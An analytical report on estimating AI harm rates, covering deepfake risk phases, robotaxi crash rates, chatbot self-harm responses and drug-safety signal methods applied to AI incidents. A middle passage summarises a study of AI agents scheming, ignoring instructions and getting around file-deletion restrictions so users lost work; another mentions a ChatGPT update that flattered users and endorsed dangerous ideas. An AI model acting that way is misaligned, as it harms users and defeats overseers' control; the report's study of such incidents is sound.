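Stars are also a doubtful measure of use. They show how many programmers took an interest in a tool, not how many fake videos people made with it, and a fraudster who pays for a commercial app doesn't add a star. The problem is clearest at the end of the series, from February to September 2025. The AIID recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month in that period, more than in any earlier one, yet the risk signal was close to its long-run average because the number of stars had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had returned to normal or stars had just grown faster than incidents.

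The team also suggests that platforms can act where governments can't reach anonymous users. It reports that risk fell sharply after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020, whereas later laws and international declarations had no such effect. The argument is reasonable, but the TikTok result is weak evidence for it. The test compared the three months before the update with the three months after, and the AIID was recording about 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so the comparison probably rests on one or two incidents.

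The phase label depends on the rule as well. The main analysis uses a simplified scheme with three phases and calls the period since March 2022 "endemic unmitigated". Under the original six phases the same period becomes "endemic mitigated", because the signal falls below the cutoff for the more serious label and declines slightly. The team prefers "unmitigated" because nobody has shown that any outside measure reduced the risk in a lasting way. With five stretches instead of three, the most recent months get yet another label:

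| Stretches in the series | Phases in the scheme | Label for September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Three | Endemic unmitigated |
| Three | Six | Endemic mitigated |
| Five | Six | Rare mitigated |

The self-driving labels are just as sensitive. Moving one cutoff to half a standard deviation above the average changes the label for 26 of the 128 months from "endemic unmitigated" to "endemic mitigated". For deepfakes, the choice could determine whether a regulator acts, because under the team's scheme the first label in the table is grounds for immediate investigation and the last is a long-term goal.

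## How can a rate be estimated when usage data are missing?

Researchers can count both crashes and miles driven for robotaxis, although calculating a fair crash rate takes some work even with reliable mileage figures. Outsiders seldom know how much people use chatbots, coding agents and deepfake tools, let alone how often that use could lead to a particular harm, so they have to estimate exposure from other data.

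### Robotaxi crashes per million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That total includes commercial service, which California's test-mileage reports left out. The latest comparison with human drivers, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, gives these rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
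|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo bases the human rates on police crash records and traffic estimates for the areas where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The weighting matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The human rate can therefore change when Waymo's routes change. The human rate was 3.91 in Waymo's previous edition, which covered driving up to March 2026.

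The US road safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction in the other two rows, so they may understate the difference.

Comparing all crashes, however minor, would be misleading. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo has to report such collisions if they cause any damage, whereas human drivers leave well over half of damage-only crashes unreported. Serious crashes are easier to compare but scarce. Waymo had about three, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. One more Waymo crash would have lowered the reduction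 from 95% to 93%.

These figures come from the company itself, but other researchers can check them against federal crash reports. An independent study found a smaller gap in the same direction, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study*, 2026). Analysts caution that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the rates may not hold elsewhere (Quartz, 2026).

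Even when the mileage is known, an analyst has to choose the unit of exposure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. An empty robotaxi can still hit a pedestrian, so a measure of the risk to people on the street should include every mile. Rides are a better unit for the risk to a passenger on one trip. If empty miles per ride increase, crashes per ride can rise while crashes per mile stay level.

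Exposure is less certain for the industry as a whole. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US autonomous vehicles went from 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. They had good crash counts, with 537 federal reports in the first year and 1,021 in the second, mostly of property damage. But they had no mileage total for 2025, so they estimated one from Waymo's mileage. They assumed that Waymo accounts for a little under 60% of all autonomous miles, the average of two rough estimates. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 at the lower estimate of 49% and about 7.5 at the higher estimate of 68%. Both are below 9.4, so the rate appears to have fallen under either estimate.

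### Asking a question that data can answer

Mengesha and colleagues designed their method for cases with much worse data. An analyst first writes a question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is the *subject*, the people or things at risk. O is the *opportunity*, whatever exposes them to the harm. R is the *risk event* to count, and T is the *timeframe*.

A question can be worded so narrowly that there is little or nothing to count. If the subject is teenagers and the risk event is a suicide that a chatbot assisted, an incident database will contain few matches but many more near-matches, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived an attempt. The team treats a large number of near-matches as a hint that the question is too narrow.

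The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, usually consecutive years. Each estimate falls into one of four tiers:

1. **Direct measurement.** An authoritative source already has the number, as with federal crash reports.
2. **Stand-ins.** The analyst combines several partial sources, such as surveys, user numbers and company statements.
3. **Expert judgement.** No usable figures exist, so specialists suggest a plausible range.
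4. **Abstention.** The analyst gives no estimate, because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree.

The result deserves only as much confidence as the weaker of the two estimates. Incident databases provide a minimum for harm, since the cases they record are supposed to have happened.

The team could not estimate a rate of wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors. The American Civil Liberties Union had documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024. Seven federal agencies had run about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but state and local police run most searches, and nobody keeps a full count of those. The true number of wrongful arrests could be close to the documented number or many times higher.

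### Four outcomes

If both estimates are good enough, the analyst compares their growth:

**change in harm per use = change in total harm ÷ change in exposure**

The direction of exposure and the direction of harm per use together give one of four labels:

| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Mitigating: keep monitoring |
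| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating: protect those still at risk | Receding: continue the current approach |

These labels describe only directions. A harm can be labeled "mitigating" even if it injures more people every year, as long as use grows faster than injuries, and even if there is no evidence that a safeguard caused the improvement. The label also differs in meaning from "endemic and mitigated" in Abraham and colleagues' phases, which refers to a level of risk that controls have brought down.

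### Chatbots and self-harm

The team's main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It asks how many of those conversations a year include a response that encourages the user or fails to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so the team built it from stand-ins:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the US.
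2. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services fell from about 75% to 60%. Scaling up for the rest gives 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end, or roughly 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
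4. From OpenAI's test results, the team estimated that 60% of responses in such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation (rate) | 0.60 | 0.33 | × 0.56 |

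The paper inverts the fraction in the last step, printing 3/1.7 = 0.55 when the change in the rate is 1.7/3. Its conclusion is still right. Exposure rose and the rate fell, so the label is "mitigating", even though the estimated number of bad conversations grew by about 1.6 million.

Yearly totals don't show that bad conversations became less frequent in the second half of 2025. By Mengesha and colleagues' own figures, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024, roughly 140,000 in July 2025 and about 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly number ended near where it began, although seven times as many people were using chatbots. A reader who sees only that the yearly total rose from 2.4 to 4 million would probably assume that the problem was still growing at the end of 2025. The team acknowledges that its method misses a spike and reversal within a period.

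### How sure is the label?

The team ran a simulation instead of relying on single estimates. It chose an uncertainty factor for each of the four numbers (harm and exposure in each year). A factor of 2 around an estimate of 4 million means the true value has a 95% chance of lying between 2 and 8 million. The team used factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, and describes both as rough estimates. The simulation drew random values for all four numbers many times and recorded the label each time. It counted a draw as unclassifiable if either trend was within about 5% of flat.

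The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

On the team's own assumptions, the chance that chatbots became safer per conversation is higher than 58.6%. The team applies a penalty when the draws disagree about a trend's direction, which moves some of the probability from the four labels into "unclassifiable". Without the penalty, the same inputs give about 82% mitigating, 14% escalating and 4% unclassifiable. The penalty is a reasonable way to discourage overconfidence, but it means that most of the 31.6% labelled unclassifiable comes from a rule the team chose, and little of it from draws in which a trend was flat.

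A deeper weakness in this example is that the simulation draws harm and exposure independently, even though the team calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad responses. If the team overestimated the number of relevant conversations by half, it also overestimated the number of bad ones by half, and the rate would be unaffected. The uncertainty in the rate comes from the share of bad responses, which the simulation never varies directly.

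### Stable and changing errors

The 0.15% figure comes from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, a company announcement OpenAI published in October 2025. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly change the result. It also has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of real cases. The company says its estimates may change materially and later ones may not be comparable.

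The team applied this one figure to every company's chatbot in both years, so estimated exposure tripled only because the estimated number of users tripled. Nobody measured whether people became more or less likely to talk to a chatbot about suicide.

An error of the same proportion in both years would not change the estimated trend. Suppose the true share was 0.30% in both years. Exposure would then be 8 million and 24 million, still a tripling. In general, if every estimate is too high by a factor of *b*, the growth figure is (*b* × second year) ÷ (*b* × first year), and the *b* cancels. This is the main reason to estimate a trend when nobody can measure the level.

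An error in the estimated share doesn't cancel out if it changes from year to year. If the true share was 0.10% in 2024 and 0.15% in 2025, exposure rose from 2.7 million to 12 million, or 4.5 times. A change like that is plausible. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information by December 2025, twice as many as in 2024. But new users might be less likely than early ones to discuss such topics, which would lower the share.

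The rate would still be 0.60 in 2024, because the estimate of bad conversations would shrink in proportion to exposure. Any fall in the rate has to come from the team's percentages for bad responses. Those percentages are based on difficult test conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad answers, and OpenAI says that error rates on them don't represent normal use. The true share of bad responses was probably well below 60% in 2024, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high.

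The downward trend could still be right if the tests exaggerated the problem equally in both years. The evidence that they did is mixed. Between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, the team's figures imply a 60% reduction in bad responses, close to the 65% that OpenAI estimated from real conversations. The figures match poorly over a longer period. They imply an 87% reduction between GPT-4o, the default model until August 2025, and the October model, but clinicians who compared those two models on hard conversations about suicide and self-harm found only 52% fewer undesired answers.

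Other companies' chatbots may not have improved at the same pace either. The rate for 2025 changes noticeably under less favourable assumptions:

| Assumption | Rate in 2025 | Compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's figures | 0.33 | × 0.56 |
| ChatGPT improved by only 52% from August 2025 | about 0.42 | × 0.70 |
| Other companies' chatbots didn't improve at all | about 0.42 | × 0.71 |
| Both | about 0.49 | × 0.81 |

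Harm per conversation falls in every row, so "mitigating" is a fair label if other chatbots did not get worse. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Harm could also have risen in a smaller group while the average fell. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented personas, has far fewer users than ChatGPT but is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known suicide cases. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for character platforms. A company could avoid much of this guesswork by examining a random sample of its own conversations.

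### Dividing incidents by general AI use

A simpler approach is to compare all incidents with all use. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile to see whether the most advanced AI systems were becoming more reliable. They combined several series into an incident index and several others into a usage index, setting each series to 1 in 2023 where data existed.

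The incident index combines lawsuits, AIID entries about generative AI, and enforcement figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index combines ChatGPT and Gemini users, ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models process, and, with double weight, business spending on AI models. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

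The team tested this by removing one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception excluded both AIID incidents and lawsuits, leaving only the company figures, which have very little data for 2023.

This is good evidence that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, but much weaker evidence that AI became safer, because the ratio of incidents to use would also fall if a smaller share of harms were recorded. Removing one series at a time can't reveal a problem that several series share. AIID incidents roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold. The AIID's few editors could hardly have increased their output 19-fold to match the usage index, whatever happened to the rate of harm. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention.

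The company figures have a different bias, because a banned account or removed post may be a harm the company prevented, and better detection raises the number. The only comparison within a single company uses OpenAI's enforcement actions and ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025, actions grew 5.1-fold and messages 5.8-fold, so actions per message fell by only about 12%. Neither this figure nor the 80% measures a change in the risk of using AI, and the team says three yearly points can't establish a trend statistically.

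### Dividing incidents by online discussion

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study from the London-based Centre for Long-Term Resilience, addresses the reporting problem instead. The researchers looked for AI systems that schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued goals their users or developers didn't intend. They also included related behaviour that met only part of this definition, such as openly ignoring an instruction. In some cases, coding agents got around restrictions on deleting files, and users lost important work.

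The researchers searched X for posts that combined words about AI with words about scheming and included a screenshot or a link to a shared chat. They collected more than 183,000 transcripts, scored them for evidence of scheming, kept those that scored at least five out of nine, and merged duplicates. That left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. The number of incidents was 4.9 times higher in the last month than in the first.

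To check whether people were posting about more incidents simply because scheming had become a popular topic, the team counted posts that discussed scheming. Those posts rose only 1.7-fold, so incidents grew about 2.9 times as much as discussion did.

That comparison is useful, but discussion of scheming is a proxy for attention and a poor measure of how much people use AI agents. Many more people may have been using agents by March, and for longer tasks. If agent use had also grown 2.9-fold, the result would be consistent with no change in how often agents misbehave. Discussion is also an imperfect measure of attention. When a shocking incident itself sets off discussion, dividing by discussion removes part of a real increase. A user who posts a screenshot of deleted files may also never join a conversation about scheming.

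The formula for reported incidents, exposure × rate × reporting probability, helps explain why these two studies seem to disagree. Dividing by use leaves rate × reporting probability, which fell in Trout and colleagues' data. Dividing by attention leaves roughly exposure × rate, which rose in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' data. Both results could occur with a constant rate if people used AI much more and reported a smaller share of incidents. The studies also cover different periods and different kinds of harm, so they don't contradict each other.

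### Attacks and fraud

For deliberate harm, exposure is the number of attempts, and most failed attempts leave no public record. A company's usage figures include chatbot conversations that end well, but scam calls that victims ignore usually aren't counted anywhere.

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms lead to data breaches. The telecoms company Verizon publishes yearly figures on security incidents. Confirmed breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 in the year to October 2024 to 50 in the year to October 2025, while breaches at financial firms of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. The team considers the drop at large firms mostly noise. About 87% of the recorded incidents at large firms were breaches in the first year, and 96% in the second. Attackers can't be succeeding that often, so the firms probably handled most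 failed attacks themselves without telling Verizon's sources.

The team abstained from estimating a rate. It could have counted financial firms with at least 1,000 employees instead, and there are probably between 1,500 and 2,500 of these worldwide. But that number hardly changes from year to year, even if each firm faces ten times as many attacks.

The team also abstained on deepfake investment scams, where the choice of denominator could reverse the answer. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. About 249 million American adults use the internet, a number that has barely changed since 2023. Dividing complaints by internet users would suggest that the risk to each person rose by about half. But if scam attempts had quadrupled over the same year, the success rate per attempt would have fallen by more than 60%. The team thinks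 attempts probably grew faster than losses, but has no reliable count of attempts.

The complaints are also a poor count of harm. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and many victims wouldn't know whether a scammer had used it. Older surveys suggest that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a consumer organisation.

Even a perfect count of attempts would need careful interpretation, because attackers decide how many to make. If AI lets a gang send ten times as many messages and each is half as likely to work, the gang gets five times as many victims. Under the method, this would count as "mitigating", because harm per attempt has halved. For fraud, the number of victims per thousand people would better measure the danger to the public, while the success rate per attempt would show whether people and filters are getting better at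 stopping scams.

AI companies can see some attempts that never reach the public record. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users or groups that had broken its rules while seeking help with attacks between March 2025 and February 2026. The count includes only those Anthropic caught on its own models, so it could rise because there are more attackers or because detection improves.

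## How does drug safety find a warning among millions of reports?

Medicines regulators, too, usually lack reliable data on how many people take each drug. They receive millions of reports a year, far more than any list of AI incidents contains. Software first flags drugs with an unusual mix of reported problems. Researchers then check these drugs in health records, which also cover patients who took the drug and stayed well.

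The software stage could work for AI if reports named the product and described failures in consistent terms. It would help people decide what to investigate, but it couldn't show whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous.

### Spontaneous reporting

Clinical trials are often too small or too short to reveal rare or delayed side effects. After a drug goes on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to regulators, without having to prove that the drug caused them. Regulators call this *spontaneous reporting*.

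The European Medicines Agency (EMA) collects these reports in a database called EudraVigilance. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines in 2025, concerning about 1.13 million individual cases. A case can have several reports because new information about a patient is added in a further report.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been handling about 6 million reports a year on drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and other products. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace seven older databases, including its drug database, FAERS. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration Adverse Event Monitoring System* (Lakhan, 2026) reports a count of 32.8 million FAERS reports on launch day. About 2.1 million of them dated from 2025, and more from that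 year had yet to be added.

Very few of these reports lead to a new warning. EMA gives these figures for 2025:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Statistical screening outputs | 14,555 |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals that the EU's safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Recommended changes to product information | 26 |

Only 33 of the 60 confirmed signals came from EMA, or about one for every 36 potential signals it reviewed. National regulators contributed the other 27. The committee was still assessing 21 of the 60 at the end of the year. One signal concerned older people who needed hospital treatment after receiving a live chikungunya vaccine, and it led the European Commission to request a full review.

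The FDA warns that its reports cannot be used to estimate how often a side effect occurs. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, from the Association of Immunization Managers, quotes the notice that users must accept before they see the figures. The notice also says that the data alone cannot be used to track changes in rates over time or compare rates between products. People often try to use AI incident lists for these same purposes, with a tiny fraction of the data.

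### Comparing shares instead of counts

Regulators instead look for *disproportionality*, meaning that one kind of event makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. Suppose a database holds 10,000 reports about AI systems. Of these, 400 are about System X, and 40 of those 400 concern a failure F, such as deleting a user's files.

| | Failure F | Other failures | Total |
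|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other systems | 240 | 9,360 | 9,600 |
| Total | 280 | 9,720 | 10,000 |

F accounts for 10% of X's reports and 2.5% of everyone else's. Dividing one share by the other gives the *proportional reporting ratio*:

**(40 ÷ 400) ÷ (240 ÷ 9,600) = 4**

The *reporting odds ratio* compares F with other failures instead of with the total:

**(40 ÷ 360) ÷ (240 ÷ 9,360) = 4.33**

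(Definitions vary. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, compare X's share of the F reports with its share of all other reports, which gives 3.86.)

The odds ratio doesn't require usage data. The number of reports depends on exposure, failure rate and reporting probability. X's exposure is the same for F as for its other failures, so it cancels out. Some reporting differences cancel too. If X's users were three times as likely to report every kind of failure, X would have 120 reports of F and 1,080 others, and the ratio would still be 4.33. It would also stay the same if users of every system became three times as likely to report F. But it would change if people became more likely to report F only when X was responsible.

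However, the ratio shows only whether F is unusually common *relative to X's other failures*. If X caused ten times as much harm per use as its rivals in every category, its mix of reports would look normal and the ratio would still be 1.

### Small counts and alarm thresholds

A third measure compares the actual number of reports with an expected number. F accounts for 2.8% of all reports, so X's 400 reports should include 11.2 about F if X were typical. The *information component* is the logarithm, to base 2, of actual over expected reports, after adding 0.5 to each:

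**log₂((40 + 0.5) ÷ (11.2 + 0.5)) = 1.79**

A value of 0 means the numbers match, and each additional point means a doubling. Here, X has about 3.5 times as many reports as expected.

The added 0.5 hardly matters for X but matters a great deal for rare events. *Advances in Ontology-Based Mining of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2025) compares one report where 0.001 were expected with 100 reports where 0.1 were expected. Both have a plain ratio of 1,000, although the single report could easily be a coincidence or a typing error.

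| Reports | Expected | Plain ratio | Ratio after adding 0.5 | Information component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 167.5 | 7.39 |
| 40 | 11.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.79 |

Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls weakly supported ratios towards 1. Norén, Hopstadius and Bate recommend it to guard against chance associations when expected counts are low.

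Regulators and researchers need a threshold for raising an alarm. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists a common rule with three conditions: a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4. Chi-square measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. System X meets all three conditions, with a ratio of 4, 40 reports and a chi-square of about 77.

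When EMA tested its own screening, it required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio entirely above 1. X's interval runs from about 2.9 to 5.5, so it passes again. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs linked to severe muscle breakdown, uses a stricter rule that X would fail because it requires more than 100 reports.

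Lower thresholds catch more real problems but produce more false alarms. Large databases make this trade-off worse, since 1,000 products and 1,000 kinds of event give a million pairs to check. Tan and colleagues warn that simple ratios, which treat every pair separately, can produce too many false discoveries. They also recommend checking how uncertain a ratio is, not only whether it passes the threshold. An estimate of 1.5 with a plausible range of 1.45 to 1.65 is much more informative than the same estimate with a range of 1.05 to 4.95.

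### How the ratio can mislead

X's ratio can change even if X's behavior stays the same. Suppose F becomes much more common in the other systems and now accounts for 960 of their 9,600 reports. F's share is then 10% for both X and the others, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1. This effect, called *masking*, means X no longer stands out even though it still deletes just as many files.

If one product causes the masking, analysts can remove its reports. Suppose system Y accounts for 1,000 of the other reports, including 745 about F. Without Y, the others have 215 reports of F out of 8,600, which is 2.5% again, and X's ratio returns to 4. But removal doesn't help if F has become more common across the whole industry, because no normal products are left for comparison. This could happen if every company adopted the same flawed component.

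| Situation | F's share for X | F's share for others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 of 400 | 240 of 9,600 | 4 |
| F spreads among other systems | 40 of 400 | 960 of 9,600 | 1 |
| The same, after removing Y | 40 of 400 | 215 of 8,600 | 4 |
| Publicity doubles reports of F in X | 80 of 440 | 240 of 9,600 | 7.3 |
| X's other failures halve | 40 of 220 | 240 of 9,600 | 7.3 |

In the last row, X has become safer, yet its ratio has nearly doubled. Publicity about F produces the same ratio, so analysts need to check the counts behind a rising ratio before deciding that F has become more common.

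#### Publicity and age

Lakhan lists media attention, regulatory warnings and lawsuits among the reasons people may report some events more readily than others. It can be hard to separate publicity from harm, as with the French thyroid drug Levothyrox. Its manufacturer introduced a new formula in March 2017, and the media began covering complaints that July. *AI-based Approach for Safety Signals Detection from Social Networks* (2022) counted the phrase "side effects" in the hormonal disorders section of an online forum and found 8 mentions in 2016, 183 in 2017 and 14 in 2019.

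The only peak ran from August 2017 to January 2018, after the coverage had begun. This timing doesn't strongly support the study's conclusion that early detection was possible from May. Patients may have noticed side effects only after reading about them, or the news may have prompted people who were already unwell to post. The forum counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Reports may also decline as a product ages, even if its use doesn't. In the *Weber effect*, named after an early study of anti-inflammatory drugs, reports rise for about two years after launch and then fall. Doctors have less reason to report a side effect they already know well. Not every drug follows this pattern, but it makes a new drug hard to compare with an old one. New AI models could have a much shorter version of the same problem, because users test them intensively and post about them in the first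 few weeks.

#### Duplicates and missing reports

A patient, a doctor and a manufacturer may all report the same event. Unless somebody links the three reports, one event can satisfy a rule that requires three. The FDA says its data contain many duplicates, despite its efforts to process them. Anyone who applied these ratios to the AIID would also need to count incidents instead of reports.

Most side effects are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared spontaneous reports with more intensive monitoring. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Across that range, 100 side effects could produce 18 reports in one setting and 2 in another, a ninefold difference.

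Severe reactions are reported more often on average, but in 19 studies of specific serious reactions, a median of 85% still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which only 4% were reported to the national system.

Reporting also varies by type of reaction. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006) compared British reports with hospital records for 20 types in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*. Some types had no reports, while others had 30% more reports than hospital cases. This variation doesn't bias the odds ratio if each type has the same reporting probability for every drug, but it does if doctors associate a reaction with one drug and look for it only in patients who take that drug.

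### Does screening find real side effects?

EMA tested its statistical screening method on older EudraVigilance data to see whether it could have found side effects earlier. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* reports that screening added substantially to what regulators found by other means. Screening worked best when combined with trials, active surveillance and manufacturers' safety reviews. In 2025, about 85% of the signals that the EU committee assessed included EudraVigilance data.

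The choice of formula seems to matter less than the threshold. Researchers who compared common methods across several databases found that the reporting odds ratio, with a suitable threshold, could approximate any of the other methods. Most alarms did not match an established side effect, although some may have been real effects that nobody had yet confirmed.

Testing a method on known side effects can also make it look better than it would be at finding unknown ones, because doctors may report a reaction more often after a warning has told them to look for it. EMA's focus on earlier detection partly avoids this problem, since reports filed before a side effect became known are less likely to result from an official warning.

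### Checking a signal in health records

A signal justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the drug is responsible. To find out, researchers need to know how many people took the drug and how often the same illness occurs without it. *Active surveillance* gets this information from routine records instead of relying on people to report problems. The FDA's Sentinel system uses health insurance claims. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with healthcare organisations, links vaccination records to medical visits.

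These systems can calculate rates, but they contain coding errors and miss illnesses that never lead to a medical visit. Researchers therefore often read a sample of the underlying hospital charts to confirm the diagnoses.

Checking the records every week creates a statistical problem. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has about a 14% chance if researchers run it five times as data accumulate, and the chance keeps growing with every look. *Sequential testing* sets a higher bar so that the total chance of a false alarm stays within a chosen limit. (Control charts, which hospitals and factories use to watch for changes in a process, also deal with repeated checks.)

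Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, describe several sequential tests, one of which works like a bet. Suppose a group makes up 8% of vaccinated people, and researchers want to know whether it accounts for more than twice that share, or 16%, of reports about a side effect. A simplified version of the test would go as follows:

1. Start with an imaginary £1.
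2. Multiply it by 1.84 whenever a report comes from the group, and by 0.84 whenever it comes from anyone else.
3. Raise an alarm if the money ever reaches £290.

If the group's true share is 16%, the bet is fair, because 0.16 × 1.84 + 0.84 × 0.84 = 1. A fair bet that starts at £1 has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching £290, no matter how often researchers check. If they watch 29 groups, the chance of any false alarm is at most 29 in 290, or 10%. But if half the reports come from the group, the money typically passes £290 after about 26 reports.

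The team applied its tests to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Depending on the version of the test, men aged 18 to 29 would have been flagged after 34 to 111 reports, a number reached between 22 February and 20 April 2021.

That is fast, but the team looked back at the data knowing that myocarditis was the problem. A regulator would have had to choose it from many possible side effects, perhaps because of early case studies. Even without a vaccine, young men get myocarditis more often than most people, so their large share of the reports didn't by itself show that the vaccine was responsible.

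Health records helped to settle that question. Researchers using the Vaccine Safety Datalink compared people who had recently received an mRNA vaccine with people who had received one a few weeks earlier. For all ages combined, the difference in myocarditis was too small to trigger an alarm, but people aged 12 to 39 had a clear excess of cases in the first week after vaccination. Researchers knew to examine that group from the spontaneous reports, and the health records confirmed the risk.

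### Could this work for AI?

No published study seems to have screened reports about chatbots or AI agents for disproportionality, as regulators do with drug reports. Mengesha and colleagues also found no agreement on how to analyse AI incident data or compare them over time.

The myocarditis study is the closest attempt, because its authors designed the method partly for algorithmic decisions. They also tried it on mortgage data, where it found groups already known to face discrimination. But they had no reports from a real complaint system, so they had to assume how applicants would report bad decisions. The method also requires knowing the make-up of the whole user population, and they explicitly exclude catalogues of one-off events, such as the AIID, from its scope.

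#### The product keeps changing

A drug usually keeps the same active ingredient for decades, whereas an AI company can change a model overnight. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and users complained that it flattered them and endorsed dangerous ideas. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. A database that recorded only "ChatGPT" would have mixed complaints about the update with complaints about earlier versions.

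Suppose a new version of system X has 80 reports, including 16 about F, while the old version has 320, including 8 about F. If F makes up 2.5% of other systems' reports, the new version's ratio is 8, but combining the two versions lowers it to 2.4. A dangerous new version could go unnoticed if it made up a smaller share of the combined reports.

Many reports don't name the product, so nobody could put most deepfake scams, for instance, in the right row of the table. A report may also name an app but not the model inside it. If ten apps use the same faulty model, its failures could be spread across ten rows, none with enough reports to trigger a warning. Drug databases have a milder version of this problem when reporters use different names for the same ingredient, but regulators can look up what a medicine contains.

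#### There is no shared vocabulary

Drug regulators code side effects using a shared dictionary called MedDRA, according to the FDA. Without something similar for AI, reports of the same failure might be split across categories, with one person classifying deleted files as "data loss", another as "loss of control" and a third as "user error".

Categories that regulators designed for hardware can miss how AI medical devices fail. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 FDA reports linked to 823 AI devices. About 91% had the label "malfunction", which doesn't show whether the device performed badly for one group of patients or deteriorated as the patient population changed. Two had the label "death", but neither report attributed the death to the device. Every report lacked the event location, and 32% lacked the event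 date.

The reports also came mostly from a few types of device. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of them, but in their table the four largest product types account for 82%. One type, which identifies microbes, accounts for a third of all the reports. A comparison group with that many reports of misidentified microbes would be a poor baseline for software that reads X-rays.

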